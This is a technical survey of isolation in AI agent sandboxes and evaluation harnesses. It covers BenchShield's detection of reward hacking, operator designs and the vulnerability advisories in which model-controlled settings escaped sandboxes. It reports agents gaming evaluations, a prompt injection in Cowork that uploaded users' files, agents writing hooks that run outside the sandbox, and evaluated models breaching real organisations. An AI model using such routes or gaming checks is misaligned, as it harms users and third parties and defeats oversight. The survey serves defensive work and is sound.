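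BenchShield divides an evaluation into six stages: setup, the agent's work, handing over the result, scoring it, collecting the score, and releasing information such as logs. Its model has six structural rules:

1. The agent cannot see protected material, such as hidden answers.
2. It cannot change anything that belongs to the scorer.
3. Only declared files pass from the agent to the scorer.
4. The reported score comes from the scorer's own output.
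5. A crash or timeout never counts as success.
6. Logs and leftover files do not reveal protected material or affect later runs.

A separate requirement, that accepted work actually does what the task intended, needs human or model judgement.

Zheng and colleagues wrote the rules in TLA+, a language for describing how a system can change from one state to the next. A program called TLC then explored the model's possible states to check that safe configurations never break a rule, that an honest agent can still finish, and that removing a protection produces an example of the resulting failure. The second check matters because a system that blocks all work would also never break a rule. TLC examined only the model, so the result applies to the containers that run the evaluations only if they enforce what the model assumes.

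The model also has to be connected to each task, which the task's author does with labels. In one task, the agent groups telephone billing records that belong to the same customer. The author can label the records as visible, the correct answers as hidden, and the file of groups as the only permitted submission. BenchShield checks these labels, and an author cannot use them to change the six rules or erase a recorded event. If the author forgets to label the answer file, the file still appears in the analysis, and BenchShield reports the missing label. BenchShield's trusted base includes the code that checks labels, records events and reaches verdicts, as well as the host and container software, but not the agent or most of the code supplied with a task.

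### BenchShield's tests

Zheng and colleagues collected 456 agent runs from more than 31,000 public ones, and three annotators reviewed each. They found reward hacking in 314, or 69%. The collection includes runs in which researchers had prompted agents to cheat, so this figure does not estimate how common reward hacking is. Half of the first attempts came more than 60% of the way through the run, typically after legitimate work, so a check at the start would miss most of them.

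The first test measured whether BenchShield could find these weaknesses before an agent ran. Across five trials combined, it found the complete chain of weaknesses behind 77 to 100% of the known exploits, depending on the benchmark. BenchJack, an earlier auditing tool, found 23 to 94%. The 100% came from twelve variants of one environment, where BenchJack also did well. BenchShield generated its own labels for this test, so the results don't show how well it works when an author makes mistakes.

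The second test covered 144 runs and asked whether the agent had actually exploited a weakness:

| Type of run | Correct verdict | Wrong verdict | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, no known weakness | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest, weakness present | 37 | 3 | 10 |
| Exploit | 50 | 2 | 8 |

BenchShield's reported accuracy of 96% covers only the 126 runs that received a verdict, of which it judged 121 correctly. Across all 144 runs, it was right 84% of the time. It never certified an exploit as a clean run, which would be the most serious error for someone relying on a score. Language models supplied some of the judgements behind these verdicts, so the accuracy is that of the whole system, not just its formal model. In a separate test on 40 runs, a model that saw only the task, the agent's transcript and the final result was right 36% of the time. That figure isn't directly comparable with BenchShield's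 because the samples differed, but the transcript alone was clearly poor evidence.

Zheng and colleagues also compared their model's predictions for six common isolation measures with what each measure would have prevented in the collected runs. Scoring in a separate environment was by far the most useful, and would have removed 82 to 95% of the exposures under each of the first four rules. Some exposures remained even where the model had predicted complete protection. For instance, an agent might find an answer in a mailbox that it had to search as part of its task, and the model counted that mailbox as public. None of the measures helped when the scorer treated a failure as success or accepted work that did not achieve the task's purpose.

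A model can also leave out a component. In one run, the service that managed the sandbox accepted unauthenticated requests from inside it, and the agent used the service to write to a protected folder. The scorer rejected the result, but no analysis of the task's files could have found the weakness, because the service was not part of the task.

### Proofs and the choice of policy

Suppose the L3M team closed every gap and proved a single theorem about the whole harness. Let H_p be the harness running under policy p, and A(p) the effects that the policy permits. With E as before, the set of effects that some sequence of model outputs could cause, the theorem would be

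E(H_p) ⊆ A(p) for every policy p.

This result would let an operator stop worrying about whether clever text might get past a check and concentrate on the grants, which are much shorter than the code. But the theorem also holds for bad policies. If someone grants the analyst's assistant both the sales database and access to any website, a hijacked model can publish the database without exceeding those grants.

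A better policy would split the work between two agents, one that can read the database but has no network access and one that can search the web but has no access to the database. If everything the first agent sends to the second fits in a fixed k bytes, and nothing else passes between them, at most 8k bits about the database can leak, however much the second agent sends out. With 100 bytes, the limit is 800 bits, which is too little for the database but enough for a password, so the operator still has to decide what the first agent may read. L3M provides the separate grants but does not yet enforce such a limit, and it cannot guarantee that the agents have no other channel, such as the timing of their messages.

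Someone also has to choose what the theorems state. *L3M* suggests that agents could improve the harness's own code, but warns that an agent could get a change accepted by weakening a theorem instead of satisfying it. The paper therefore recommends that someone other than the agent control the specification. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* similarly recommends that, for proofs from untrusted sources, including unreviewed AI-generated proofs, a person write the theorem's statement in a trusted environment. A separate tool should then confirm that the submitted proof establishes exactly that statement.

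Even then, using more than one proof checker is sensible. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026), a malicious program could exploit a bug in Lean's kernel to get any theorem accepted, even through the recommended tool. The independent checker nanoda did not have the bug. L3M's appendix names Lean 4.32.0, which came before the fix. Exploiting the bug takes deliberate effort, so there is little reason to doubt theorems that the Amazon team proved in good faith, but the team should upgrade before it accepts proofs from an agent.

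## What operators of agent platforms report about their designs and failures

For platforms without proofs like L3M's, the main public evidence comes from their operators' manuals, engineering posts and incident reports. A manual shows how the designers meant the system to work and which settings a caller can change, while an incident report shows one way a design failed. Neither shows how often a design withstands attacks, because operators rarely publish how many they faced and cannot count the ones they missed. Admitted failures are usually better evidence than claims of success, since a company has little reason to invent a failure.

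### From a template to a running sandbox

Agent Sandbox, the Kubernetes project whose admission policy came up earlier, documents the separation between the operator's choices and the caller's in unusual detail. Kubernetes' *Overview* describes it as an orchestrator, which manages pods and leaves the isolation itself to a runtime such as gVisor or Kata. A sandbox normally starts in four steps:

1. An administrator writes a *template*, which Kubernetes' *Warm Pool Quickstart* calls an "admin-owned blueprint".
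2. The administrator creates a *warm pool*, which names the template and the number of sandboxes to keep ready. Agent Sandbox's controller, the program that manages these objects, starts that many in advance.
3. The caller creates a *claim*, which names the pool.
4. The controller assigns one of the waiting sandboxes to the claim and starts another to refill the pool.

The pool saves time because starting a pod adds about a second, according to Kubernetes (2026), a noticeable delay when someone returns to an idle agent. At the retailer, an administrator might keep 20 spreadsheet sandboxes ready, and the assistant would claim one when the analyst uploads her file.

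Claims used to be simpler. Google Cloud's *Agent Sandbox CRDs* documents an older version with a single field, the template's name. The current Agent Sandbox reference lists five:

| Field in the claim | What the caller can do | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Warm pool | Choose a pool, and so the template behind it | The pool must exist |
| Lifecycle | Set when the sandbox shuts down | With no end time, the claim never expires |
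| Labels and annotations | Attach descriptive data to the pod | Label names need a prefix the operator allows, and most system annotations are forbidden |
| Environment variables | Add or change variables | Forbidden unless the template permits it |
| Storage volumes | Add or replace volumes | Forbidden unless the template permits it |

The template sets everything else, including the runtime, image, service account, host mounts, privileges and network rules. For environment variables and storage volumes, the template can forbid changes, permit new entries only, or also let the caller override existing ones. A caller who uses either field has to wait for a new pod, because the controller can't add variables or volumes to a running one.

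Kubernetes uses a pod's labels to decide which network rules and services apply to it. A caller who could write any label might be able to change which rules covered the sandbox, and the required prefix makes this harder.

If a template doesn't mention service-account tokens, the controller turns them off for every sandbox made from it. This is safer than the usual Kubernetes default, where a pod receives a token unless its definition or its service account turns this off. An administrator can still turn tokens on, and the safer default doesn't apply to sandboxes created without a template.

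If the template has no network rules, the defaults let the sandbox reach the public internet but block internal addresses and the cloud provider's metadata server. Hostile code could still upload the analyst's spreadsheet to any public website, so the retailer should write rules that allow no outbound traffic. The administrator must also leave the controller in charge of these rules. If the template hands network control to another system, the controller ignores the template's rules, and the sandbox has no network protection unless the other system enforces rules of its own.

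As at CoreWeave, changes to a template's image or mounts don't reach sandboxes that are already running, but changes to its network rules do, because all sandboxes from one template share those rules. By default, the pool also keeps handing out waiting sandboxes built from the old definition. If the retailer's administrator removes a wrongly mounted folder while 20 sandboxes are waiting, up to 20 later claims could still get that folder. The administrator can set the pool to replace waiting sandboxes immediately, but the controller never replaces a claimed one.

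### Rights that let a caller avoid the template

This separation works only if callers cannot create sandboxes in other ways. Kubernetes also lets a caller with the necessary permission create a sandbox object directly from a complete pod definition, and so choose the image, runtime, account and mounts. A caller who may create ordinary pods can make the same choices without Agent Sandbox. An operator should therefore let the harness create claims but allow only the controller to create sandboxes and pods.

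Crabbox, a tool that copies a developer's code to a remote machine and runs commands there, works within such limits. According to Crabbox's *Agent Sandbox Provider*, it needs permission to create, read and delete claims, to read pools, sandboxes and pods, and to run commands inside pods, but it doesn't need permission to create sandboxes or pods. Permission to run commands inside pods is still broad, because Kubernetes usually grants it for a whole namespace. If customers shared a namespace, one customer's account could run commands in another's sandbox. Operators can prevent this by giving each customer a separate namespace that contains only sandboxes.

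The published admission policy is a second barrier. It rejects any sandbox object that doesn't specify gVisor, whoever creates it. Agent Sandbox shows this both for sandboxes created directly and for those created from a template. Someone who creates a sandbox directly gets an error immediately. If the mistake is in a template, the caller can still create the claim, but the API server rejects the sandbox when the controller tries to create it. The error appears in the controller's log, so the caller may see only a claim that never becomes ready.

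The project tests the policy by sending one correct sandbox definition and 17 faulty ones to a real API server, which accepts the first and rejects the rest. This is good evidence that the rules reject the definitions they should. But the test uses only the API server, not a full cluster, so it can't show whether gVisor confines hostile code.

The policy also leaves some gaps. It applies to sandbox objects, so ordinary pods need separate rules, and it doesn't restrict images. A sandbox created directly also gets no network rules from a template. Unless the operator has written other rules, it could run under gVisor without any privileges and still reach the retailer's internal services. Running Agent Sandbox doesn't activate these checks by itself, because the policy is an example that an administrator has to install and bind to the cluster.

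The published policy accepts only gVisor, which can also cause trouble. Red Hat (2026) describes how an administrator can switch sandboxes to Kata by changing one field in the template, without any change for users. This is an advantage of keeping the runtime setting on the server, but a cluster with that policy would reject the Kata sandboxes until someone edited the policy.

### Where the harness runs

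OpenAI separates the harness, which also handles approvals, audit logs and billing, from the sandbox, which it calls compute. It allows developers to run the harness inside the sandbox and considers this convenient for prototypes, but warns that orchestration and model-directed code then share one boundary. A script the model wrote might then be able to alter the record of what the user approved.

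The split protects the harness, but the application still chooses the settings, most of them in a *manifest* that describes the new sandbox. This is reasonable for a toolkit, though a developer who serves many customers or copies values from model output into the manifest needs to add a server-side list of permitted configurations.

A reviewer can't rely on the manifest alone to learn what a sandbox contains. When a run begins, the toolkit uses a live sandbox if the application supplies one. Otherwise it tries to resume from the saved state of an interrupted run, and then from any other saved state the application provides. It applies the manifest only if it has none of these. The sandbox may therefore hold files left by earlier scripts, even if the manifest has changed since. A new sandbox can also start from a *snapshot*, a saved copy of an old workspace. Snapshots leave out remote storage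 mounted in the old workspace, but the files they contain are model-influenced input and need the same care as any other such input.

Anthropic has run the harness for Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work, both inside and outside a virtual machine. In the first version, the agent loop ran inside the virtual machine along with the code. Nothing outside could grant an exception to this isolation, so neither hostile text nor a tired user could lead to one. In Claude Code, by contrast, a process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command, and Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injection or a careless click can cause a command to run without the sandbox.

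However, any problem starting the virtual machine made Cowork unusable. Anthropic moved the loop out of the virtual machine so that Claude could still respond and help the user fix the fault, but left code execution inside. It says the effect on security was minimal because the virtual machine still controls which files and networks that code can reach. This claim is plausible for scripts, although Anthropic gives no test results. The harness's own checks now matter more for tools that run outside the virtual machine.

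Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out of the virtual machine and onto the user's machine, because they were hard to audit inside it and some needed to work with other programs on the host, such as databases. Anthropic treats them like other software a user installs, and lets company administrators decide which to enable. The virtual machine does not confine these servers, much as Codex's sandbox does not cover its MCP tools.

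The products differ partly because they have different users. A developer can usually read a shell command before approving it, but most office workers can't, so Cowork depends on a fixed boundary instead. Even developers approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic saw that frequent requests made users less attentive, though the high approval rate may also partly reflect that most requests were sensible. Adding an operating-system sandbox, which lets routine commands run without asking the user, cut the number of requests by 84%. These figures don't measure how many harmful commands the sandbox or the users stopped.

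Anthropic's chat service, claude.ai, runs code in gVisor containers on Anthropic's servers and gives each session a new filesystem. The code has no access to the user's machine, so the main security task is to protect Anthropic's infrastructure and isolate customers from one another.

### Settings that a project or an agent can edit

Crabbox does not let a project's settings file set the cluster, its credentials file, the namespace, the warm pool, the container or the working folder, because any contributor can edit that file. According to Crabbox, a Kubernetes credentials file can start other programs, so a path chosen by a stranger could run the stranger's code on the developer's machine. A different pool or container could also receive the developer's source code and any secrets in the environment variables.

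Crabbox accepts these settings only from the user's own configuration, from environment variables or from command-line flags. This protects a developer from a hostile repository, but not from a model that writes the whole Crabbox command, including its flags. A harness that offers Crabbox as a tool should set the flags itself and let the model supply only the command to run in the sandbox.

Crabbox also checks that it is still using the same sandbox. Kubernetes lets someone delete an object and create a new one under the same name, so Crabbox records the unique identifiers of the claim, the sandbox and the pod, and compares them again just before it sends each command. Someone could still redirect the developer's code between the comparison and the command, but they would have very little time to do it.

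Docker Agent, which runs agents defined in a configuration file, is less strict on a developer's own machine. Docker's *Sandbox Mode* explains that this file can turn the sandbox on by default and list extra hosts that the sandbox may reach. If the file is in the working directory, which the agent can write to, the agent could add a host for the next run or remove the line that turns the sandbox on. Docker Agent prints the list of permitted hosts before it starts, but this helps only if the user reads it. Keeping the file in a different folder is better, because Docker Agent then mounts that folder read-only. Users can also turn the sandbox on with a command-line flag instead of relying on the file.

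### Named templates in the cloud

Docker applies stricter rules when the same tool runs an agent in the cloud. Docker Agent does not upload the working directory or the user's settings and keys. It rejects flags that refer to paths on the user's machine and refuses a local agent file before creating anything. Callers can select only templates that already exist in the cloud and cannot use an image reference instead. Secrets come from the cloud account. Docker also decided not to copy network permissions from the user's machine, because they could weaken restrictions that apply in the cloud. The sandbox stops after an hour by default, and callers can extend this to at most 24 hours.

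However, the caller can use a *kit* instead of a template. A kit is a package that defines the sandbox's software and can include network rules and requests for credentials. It may come from a local folder or someone's code repository. Docker's backend checks a kit's permissions, and its cloud service currently rejects uploaded kits that require credentials. But if an application copied the kit's name from model output, that output could select a definition the operator had never reviewed. The operator should choose the kit in advance, as it would the template.

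NVIDIA's OpenShell is designed to leave more to the caller. Callers request sandboxes from a *gateway*, the server that creates them. The gateway's operator chooses Docker, Podman, Kubernetes or micro-VMs, and sets a default image. According to NVIDIA's *Sandbox Compute Drivers*, the gateway uses that default only when the request names no image. NVIDIA's *Manage Sandboxes* also describes an experimental option that lets a caller on Kubernetes choose the runtime.

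On Kubernetes, NVIDIA's gateway creates sandbox objects directly instead of making claims. It therefore has a broad right to create them, which Crabbox doesn't have, and uses it for callers who may not have that right. This is the same problem as Hardy's compiler, unless the gateway or the cluster restricts what callers can request. An operator who runs OpenShell for people outside the company would want the cluster to enforce an admission policy.

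### Who chooses each setting

This table shows who controls the five main settings in each design, before any admission policy applies.

| Design | Runtime | Identity | Image | Mounts | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Sandbox, through a claim | Operator | Operator | Operator | Operator, who may let callers add storage | Operator |
| Agent Sandbox, created directly | Caller | Caller | Caller | Caller | Cluster's rules, though the caller can request host networking |
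| OpenAI's toolkit | Application, by choosing a provider | Application, for accounts inside the sandbox | Application if it uses Docker, otherwise not stated | Application | Not stated |
| claude.ai | Anthropic | Not stated | Not stated | Anthropic | Not stated |
| Claude Code | Anthropic, with exceptions for single commands | Not stated | None, as it runs on the user's machine | User, by choosing the workspace | Off by default |
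| Claude Cowork | Anthropic | Anthropic | Not stated | User, within limits a company can set | Anthropic, at least in part |
| Docker Agent in the cloud | Docker | Not stated | Caller, by template or kit | Nothing from the caller's machine | Cloud policy or kit |
| Docker Agent on a laptop | Docker, but the caller can turn the sandbox off | Not stated | Caller | Working directory, plus some read-only folders | Docker's defaults, plus hosts from the user and the agent file |
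| Crabbox with Agent Sandbox | Operator | Operator | Operator, through the pool | Operator | Operator |
| OpenShell on Kubernetes | Caller can choose | Not stated | Caller can choose | Not stated | A policy, but who controls it is not stated |

Identity is the least documented of the five, with no information for half the designs. A customer should ask the operator about it, because the identity can determine which company data the code may read.

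The table shows where an application needs to add its own restrictions before it forwards any value that a model could have influenced. It doesn't rank the designs by security, because those meant for developers on their own machines give the caller more control.

### When a permitted destination leaks data

Operators can also choose a setting deliberately and misjudge what it allows. Cowork's network rules had to permit traffic to Anthropic's API because the product can't work without it. Anthropic learned from an outside report that an attacker could use this permission to steal a user's files. A malicious document in the workspace contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key, and Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files to the attacker's account. The proxy that enforced the rules allowed the upload because it checked only the destination.

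Anthropic used to think of the list as the places Claude may contact. It now treats each entry as permission to use everything the destination offers, including file uploads to any account. The same reasoning applies to the retailer's code-tests template, which allows access to the company's package store. If that store also accepts uploads, the template allows more than its author probably intended.

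Anthropic fixed this by adding a proxy that passes requests to the API only if they carry the session's own token. The proxy also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere. Anthropic put it inside the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. The drawback is that code that gained full control of the virtual machine could presumably interfere with the proxy.

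Anthropic concludes that the parts an operator builds itself are usually the weakest. Its hypervisors, gVisor and seccomp filters held, but its own proxy failed. A few incidents at one company can't establish a general rule, and standard components fail too, as the Firecracker escape showed. Anthropic's conclusion is still a sensible guide to where operators should focus their testing, because outside researchers have examined the standard components for years.

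Strong isolation can make failures harder to notice. Companies that evaluated Cowork found that their security software, which monitors programs on employees' computers, couldn't detect activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

### When the isolation of evaluations failed

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed isolation failures in their cybersecurity evaluations, which test how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses. No customer chose the sandbox settings in these tests, so isolation can fail even when callers have no control over those settings.

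OpenAI reports in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its models exploited flaws in shared infrastructure, gained internet access and compromised some systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models were running with reduced safeguards, and one unreleased research model was mainly responsible. OpenAI first disclosed the incident on 21 July, and by the end of that month it had brought in the security company CrowdStrike and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine it.

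OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own evaluations. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet in connection with an outside supplier's test environment and then gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*, adds that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs, that the environments were supposed to be isolated and fictional, and that a misconfigured test caused the incidents.

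The three incidents in 141,006 runs can't be used to estimate how often sandboxes fail, because many of those runs may have used environments with no such mistake, and a review can find only what appears in the transcripts. Cybersecurity evaluations also encourage a model to look for ways into other systems, while spreadsheet analysis does not. However, the isolation failed even though both companies have more expertise than most operators, and Anthropic found its three cases only when it reviewed old runs.

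The two failures had different causes and call for different tests. OpenAI had controls in place, but its models found flaws in the systems around those controls. To find such flaws before the models do, testers have to attack the shared services as well as the sandbox, including services that nobody thinks of as part of the test. BenchShield's analysis could not detect this kind of flaw in the service that managed the sandbox. A misconfiguration like Anthropic's is easier to catch. Before each evaluation, a short program can try to reach the internet from inside the sandbox and stop the run if it succeeds. Reading the settings is not enough, because a template can specify no network access while the underlying machine fails to enforce it.

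According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's technical report acknowledges that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. An operator therefore needs someone with the authority to stop runs when a test or a log shows that a sandbox has failed.

METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis of the Hugging Face breach, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. Their analysis therefore could not cover most of the earlier weeks, when OpenAI had its best chance to prevent the breach.

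An ordinary operator can arrange a more useful check before anything goes wrong. At the retailer, someone who did not write the template could start a spreadsheet sandbox and try to reach the internet, the metadata server and the payroll files from inside it. The retailer should repeat this check whenever it changes the template, the runtime or the network, and should include sandboxes from the warm pool, which may still have the old settings.

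## What vulnerability reports show

Operators choose which failures to describe in an engineering post. A security *advisory* has a more regular form. It identifies one flaw, the versions that contain it and the version that fixes it, and the product's maker usually writes or confirms it. Most advisories have a CVE number, from a public list run by the American organisation MITRE, and those on GitHub also have an identifier beginning with GHSA. In each of these sixteen cases, a value crossed a boundary that should have stopped it. In rows with "before", the version given is the first with the fix.

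| Product | Advisory | Value that crossed the boundary | Affected versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | CVE-2025-59532 | Working directory in a tool call | 0.2.0 to 0.38.0 |
| Cursor | CVE-2026-50548 | Working directory in a tool call | Before 3.0 |
| OpenClaw | CVE-2026-27002 | Docker settings | Before 2026.2.15 |
| OpenClaw | CVE-2026-32038 | Docker network setting | Before 2026.2.24 |
| OpenClaw | CVE-2026-45001 | Model's changes to the configuration | Before 2026.4.20 |
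| OpenClaw | CVE-2026-45006 | Model's changes to the configuration | Before 2026.4.23 |
| Claude Code | CVE-2025-65099 | Package-manager plugins in a project | Before 1.0.39 |
| Claude Code | CVE-2025-59536 | Code in a project | Before 1.0.111 |
| Claude Code | CVE-2026-21852 | Contents of a malicious repository | Before 2.0.65 |
| Claude Code | GHSA-ff64-7w26-62rf | Settings file created in the sandbox | Before 2.1.2 |
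| Cursor | CVE-2026-26268 | Git settings that the agent wrote | Before 2.5 |
| Cursor | CVE-2026-48124 | Commands in a workspace settings file | Before 3.0.0 |
| GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio 2022 | CVE-2025-53773 | Text that became part of a command | 17.14.0 until before 17.14.12 |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-61620 | Chat template in a request | 0.5.1 until before 0.11.0 |
| MCP Git server | CVE-2025-68143 | Path for a new repository | Before 2025.9.25 |
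| MCP Git server | CVE-2025-68144 | Name of a version to compare or open | Before 2025.12.18 |

### A working directory that moved the sandbox's boundary

In OpenAI's Codex, the model chooses the working directory, the folder in which each shell command runs. NVD's *CVE-2025-59532*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, explains that Codex could treat this folder as the sandbox's *writable root*, the folder in which commands may change files. Suppose a developer at the retailer started Codex in the folder for sales reports. If the model named the neighbouring payroll folder as the working directory, the sandbox would let the command change the payroll files. The model could do the same with any folder that the developer's account could change.

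Miggo's *GHSA-w5fx-fh39-j5rw* (2025), a security company's AI-generated analysis of the code, traces the flaw to a single variable that set the directory in which a command ran and also determined which folder the sandbox made writable. This would have been safe only if the command's directory always lay inside the user's project. The fix uses two variables and takes the sandbox's from the user's session. NVD's description of version 0.39.0 gives the same source for the sandbox's folder and adds that Codex now canonicalises and validates the boundary. The model can still specify a different directory for a command, but doing so no longer makes that directory writable.

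To compare the two versions, let w(d) be the files under folder d that the user's account may change, and let d₀ be the folder where the user started the session. Leaving aside any other folders that the policy opens on purpose, the model could reach

⋃ w(d), taken over every folder d,

before the repair, which is every file the user may change. After the repair it can reach only w(d₀), whatever directory it writes in the call.

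Although the flaw defeated the sandbox's file rule, it did not lift the separate block on network access. A command could therefore damage the payroll scripts but could not send them anywhere, at least until someone ran an altered script outside the sandbox.

Cursor later turned out to have nearly the same flaw. According to Debian's *CVE-2026-50548*, Cursor's sandbox gave each command write access to its working directory, and the agent could set that directory. The effect was more serious because the agent could overwrite the helper program that applies the sandbox, so later commands would run without one. The user only had to give the agent a harmless task. Version 3.0 fixed this flaw and another described in MITRE's *CVE-2026-50549*, in which a path check allowed writes when canonicalisation failed.

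Two teams made the same mistake, which suggests that it is easy to make. "Working directory" sounds like a detail of how a command runs, so a developer may not notice that the sandbox's policy depends on it. A reviewer can look for such dependencies by checking, for each runtime setting, whether any tool argument can change it. An automated test can vary the arguments and check that the sandbox's settings stay the same.

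### OpenClaw's lists of forbidden settings

OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant, can run its tools in a Docker container. Until version 2026.2.15, its configuration could mount sensitive host folders, turn on host networking or switch off security filters, and OpenClaw passed these settings to Docker. The developers had in effect assumed that whoever wrote the configuration understood what each setting exposed. OSV notes that exploiting this would require either an attacker with some influence over the configuration or an operator who pastes in settings from an untrusted source. The second is plausible because people copy settings from forums and blog posts.

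According to NVD's *CVE-2026-27002*, the fix makes OpenClaw reject host networking and disabled filters when it validates its configuration. OpenClaw also checks for dangerous settings when it assembles the command that creates the container, and reports them in a security audit.

The repair was incomplete because, according to OSV's *GHSA-ww6v-v748-x7g9* (2026), OpenClaw forbade only one network mode, `host`. Docker also lets a container join another container's network, and OpenClaw still passed on requests to do so. If the retailer ran a database that accepted connections only from inside its own container, a sandbox that joined that container's network could connect to the database. OpenClaw blocked this in version 2026.2.24.

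This pair of flaws is a fair test of denylists against allowlists, because the first advisory contained both. As a workaround for people who could not upgrade, it recommended keeping the network mode at `none` or `bridge`. That advice is an allowlist with two entries:

D = {host}, L = {none, bridge}.

The denylist in the code did not include requests to join another container, so OpenClaw accepted them. It would have refused them if the code had enforced the developers' own advice, which did not list them among the allowed values. The second advisory recommends a strict allowlist. This would inconvenience operators who have created their own Docker networks, but they could add those networks by name.

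According to OSV, the second flaw requires someone to set the network mode through a *trusted-operator* configuration path, and it does not by itself let a stranger attack over the internet. The flaw might seem unimportant because an operator with that much control over OpenClaw can often weaken the sandbox in other ways.

However, the model could sometimes change the operator's settings. OpenClaw gives agents a tool for changing its configuration, with a guard meant to protect the operator's settings. According to OSV's *GHSA-7jm2-g593-4qrc* (2026), the guard did not cover sandbox policy, MCP servers, filesystem protections and several other groups of settings. OpenClaw reserves the tool for its owner, but a model working for the owner could read a hostile web page, come under an attacker's influence and save changes to those settings. None of these advisories reports anyone using this route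 to change the network mode. Still, limiting a setting to trusted operators offers weak assurance if the operator's agent can edit the same file.

Version 2026.4.20 added the missing settings to the guard. It also blocked two indirect ways of changing protected settings, through an override for a single agent and through one entry in a list. But the guard was still a denylist, and it needed another fix in version 2026.4.23. OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026) explains that the developers maintained the denylist by hand and the configuration had outgrown it. A denylist lets the model change any new setting that nobody has added to the list, whereas an allowlist would block new settings until someone permitted them.

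OpenClaw therefore replaced the denylist with an allowlist. Agents can now change a few prompt and model settings, and the rules for when a mention should get the assistant's attention. The guard blocks all other changes. According to OSV, the fix follows the principle that the model is not a trusted party, even when it uses a tool reserved for the owner.

Denylists also do badly in other projects, which suggests that the problem is not just one team's habits. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* summarises ShellSieve, a study that used a language model to propose ways around 1,709 command denylists from GitHub and a sandbox to test whether those bypasses worked. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile, depending on the kind of bypass. However, commands are harder to control than settings, and these figures include no allowlists for comparison.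 The OpenClaw history is more relevant to runtime settings because the same developers tried a denylist, extended it and then gave it up.

### Projects that run code before the user agrees

Claude Code asks users whether they trust a project's folder, but versions before 1.0.111 could run code from the project before the user answered, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-59536*. The design depended on nothing in the project taking effect while the question was on the screen. The flaw affected only people who started Claude Code in a folder they had reason to distrust, who are the people the question is meant to protect. Anthropic later said that it had stopped reading project settings until the user accepts the folder, which is consistent with this kind of failure.

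Other flaws in Claude Code also took effect before the user confirmed trust. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-65099*, versions before 1.0.39 could run a project's plugins for Yarn, a JavaScript package manager, on machines with Yarn 3.0 or later. Like pytest, Yarn can run a project's code when given an apparently harmless command. The survey that summarises ShellSieve adds CVE-2026-21852, which let a malicious repository obtain data, including the user's Anthropic API keys. Version 2.0.65 fixed it.

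In CVE-2025-59536, the action could happen before the user answered. The survey compares this to a race between a check and a later use, like the swapped invoice file, but here nothing had to change between the answer and the action. The order of events is hard to correct, and three different versions each needed a repair, because a harness does many things at startup, such as looking for installed tools and contacting its provider. Any of them may read a file that the project supplies.

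Users can misunderstand the trust question even when the order is right. Claude Code used to ask, "Do you trust the files in this folder?" According to GitLab's *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6* (2025), the dialog did not make clear that answering yes allowed Claude Code to execute files in the folder without asking again. A developer who only wanted help reading unfamiliar code could easily have agreed. Anthropic changed the wording but not the behaviour, so a user who accepts a hostile folder is still exposed. A sandbox that the project cannot configure protects users from a stranger's code better than the question does.

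### Agents that write their own settings

Even after the user has accepted a harmless project, the agent can add a settings file to it. Advisories from 2026 describe this in several products.

OSV's *GHSA-ff64-7w26-62rf* (2026) describes a flaw in Claude Code that let sandboxed code run commands outside the sandbox. The sandbox let commands write to the project's `.claude` folder. It made `settings.local.json` in that folder read-only, but did not protect `settings.json` if that file was missing when the session began. Code in the sandbox could create `settings.json` and put *hooks* in it, which are commands that the harness runs automatically at set moments. When the user next started Claude Code, the hooks would run outside the sandbox with the user's own access to the machine. The developers had apparently assumed that a missing file needed no protection. Version 2.1.2 fixes the flaw.

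This resembles the failure of OpenClaw's guard. Protecting individual files in a writable folder is a denylist for writes, and it has to include files that don't exist yet. If an agent doesn't need to write to a settings folder, making the whole folder read-only is safer.

Cursor had a similar problem with a file that Claude Code did protect. GCVE's *CVE-2026-48124* (2026) describes how Cursor versions before 3.0.0, which supported Claude-style hooks, could run hooks from `.claude/settings.local.json` when an agent finished its turn, without asking the user specifically about them. A hostile project could supply the file, or the agent could create it. The hooks ran as the user, so they could reach local data and run again after later turns. A harness that acts on another product's settings also has to protect them, because it doesn't have the other product's sandbox.

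Sometimes a program other than the harness acts on the settings. Git, the system most programmers use to record versions of their code, has its own hooks, which run on events such as saving a new version. Cursor before version 2.5 did not properly protect a project's Git settings, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-26268*. An agent under an attacker's influence could write a hook, and the developer's ordinary use of Git would then run it outside the sandbox, even though the sandbox confined the agent's own commands as intended.

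The evidence for including GitHub Copilot's CVE-2025-53773 among these cases is weaker, though people often mention it alongside them. The security company Wiz's *CVE-2025-53773* describes hostile text in source code leading Copilot to change a project's `.vscode/settings.json` file without the user's approval. MITRE's *CVE-2025-53773*, which carries Microsoft's description, mentions only command injection in Copilot and Visual Studio that lets an attacker run code on the user's machine. In command injection, text meant as data becomes part of a command. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53773* (2025) lists only Visual Studio 2022 as affected, whereas `.vscode` folders belong mainly to Visual Studio Code, a different program. Wiz may well be right, but Microsoft's description establishes only that the products had a flaw in how they built commands and that Visual Studio 17.14.12 fixed it.

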